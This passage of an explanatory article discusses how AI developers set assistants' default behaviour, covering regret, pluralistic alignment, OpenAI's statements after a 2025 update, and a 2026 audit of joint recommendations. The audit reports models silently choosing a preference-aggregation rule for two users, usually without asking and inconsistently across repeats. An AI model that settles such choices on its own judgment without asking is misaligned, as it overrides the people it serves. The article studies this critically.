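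The experiment exaggerates what happens in ordinary products, because training pushed each copy in only one direction. Dierking and colleagues say it isn't meant to describe deployed models, which developers train on many objectives at once. The models also kept the ability longer when they answered in their own words. Some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, although further training weakened this too.

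Losing this ability raises the override cost for users. Suppose each attempt to instruct the symptom assistant takes effort worth 0.6 points. If only one attempt in five works, a user needs five attempts on average, so the average override cost is 3 points.

| Average loss | Instructions always work | One attempt in five works | Instructions never work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
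| C: full explanation | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

On a settings page, changing the default takes about the same effort whichever option is the default. But training an AI assistant to behave one way by default can make other behaviour harder to get, so the people the default doesn't suit need more effort to change it. Those who give up after a few attempts look like satisfied users in the developer's records. Developers should therefore check whether people like the default, and also test how well the assistant follows requests for other behaviour before and after training.

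### Matching the mix of views

Dierking and colleagues propose a second remedy, which changes the default itself. The developer specifies how often each point of view should appear, and training then maximises reward while staying close to that target. In theory, the share of each view is proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the target counts. Suppose ordinary training makes the symptom assistant give C 98.5% of the time and A 1.5%, and the target is half each. With α = 0.5, A's share rises to 11%, and with α = 0.9 it rises to 40%. In preliminary tests in two settings, a practical version of the method moved a model closer to its target on one cultural dimension while rewarding it for taking a side on another. The researchers haven't yet shown that it preserves the ability to follow instructions.

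Matching the target also does not necessarily reduce regret, since a random mix of A and C has higher average regret than A alone. A mix makes more sense for political or moral questions, where a developer may not want millions of people to hear the same opinion.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three goals that researchers often treat as one. Overton pluralism means covering the range of views, steerable pluralism means following a specified view faithfully, and distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a population. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of a second group of the same size prefer an option. A model that reverses these figures matches the overall population exactly but misrepresents both groups.

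Of the three goals, steerable pluralism reduces regret the most because it lets individuals get what suits them, though the assistant may still need to learn what that is. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a method that learns patterns of preference from anonymous raters, then builds a reward function for a new user from a few well-chosen questions. Asking such questions at the start could save users from repeatedly correcting the default.

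### What developers say

After the GPT‑4o update in 2025, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". It said it starts from the principles in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and teaches models to apply them partly through users' ratings. It also wanted ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values.

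OpenAI didn't say in the statement what it would do when users want incompatible things. Learning from pooled ratings suggests some kind of average, but people who rate often would count for more than people who never do. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could improve the measure of how much each user benefits, but it wouldn't settle whether a large loss to a few people is worse than a small loss to many.

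OpenAI focused more on making the default easier to change. Users could already write custom instructions, and the company planned to let them choose from a shortlist of default personalities. It said users who disagree with the default should be able to adjust it as far as is safe and feasible. This approach reduces regret without requiring agreement on one default, but it helps only users who know about the settings and whose instructions work.

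OpenAI was also exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on its defaults. Such feedback would show what people want, but OpenAI would still need a way to combine it. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in constitutional AI, a method in which a list of written principles guides a model's training. Someone has to combine different people's views about which principles belong on the list and decide what happens when the principles conflict.

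### Who should choose the rule

If nobody specifies a rule for combining people's preferences, the assistant may in effect pick one. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested this with joint decisions for two people. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each saw both people's ratings of five options and had to recommend one. Half of the 2,000 cases used invented ratings and half real film ratings. In 1,200 cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the maximin option, which is the one whose lower rating is highest.

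In those cases, the models recommended a single option 93–98% of the time if the prompt didn't mention who should decide how to combine the ratings, typically without first asking the user which approach to take. If the user told the model to leave that decision to them, it almost never recommended an option. It explained which option each approach would lead to and asked which approach they wanted. When both people had the same favourite, the models recommended it in 83–100% of cases under the same instruction, so they weren't simply reluctant to answer.

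When the user let the model decide, the models always recommended an option, but they differed in how often they recommended the one with the highest total, as the table shows. Nearly all the other recommendations were the option that maximin selects.

| Recommendations matching the highest total | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented ratings, prompt silent on who decides | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
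| Invented ratings, model told to decide | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, prompt silent on who decides | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model told to decide | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The models applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. They also weren't following a fixed rule of their own, since repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

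Du didn't test minimax regret, but one of the published cases shows how it could differ from maximin.

| Rating | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D | Option E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

These five options are unrelated to the symptom assistant. Option C has the highest total and option D is the maximin choice. C is also the minimax regret choice, because it leaves the first person 3 points below their best option, while D leaves the second person 5 points below theirs. When the models could decide for themselves, GPT and Qwen picked C, and Claude picked D.

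The audit is a single-author preprint about pairs of people with numerical ratings, so it provides little evidence about how a model would balance the needs of a large population. It still gives a good reason not to let the model choose the aggregation rule. The same two people could get a different result by switching assistants or asking again, and neither would know that the assistant had applied a rule.

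The users of a default can't tell the assistant how to combine their wishes, as two people planning an evening can, because there are too many of them and most will never meet. They could vote on a rule, but for the symptom assistant, minimising average regret leads to group 1's favourite option, minimax regret to group 2's and maximin to group 3's. If users knew this and voted for whatever suited them, a vote on the rule would be a vote on the default, and group 1 would win because it has the most members. It would be fairer for people to choose a rule before they knew which group they belonged to, much as the participants chose drinks without knowing which guest they were.

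In practice, developers have authority over default behaviour because they recruit the raters, set the zero point of each reward model and decide how strongly to train. They also have a commercial reason to favour the users who pay or complain most. A developer could make its use of that authority easier to check by publishing its rule for aggregating regret before training and reporting each group's estimated regret afterwards.
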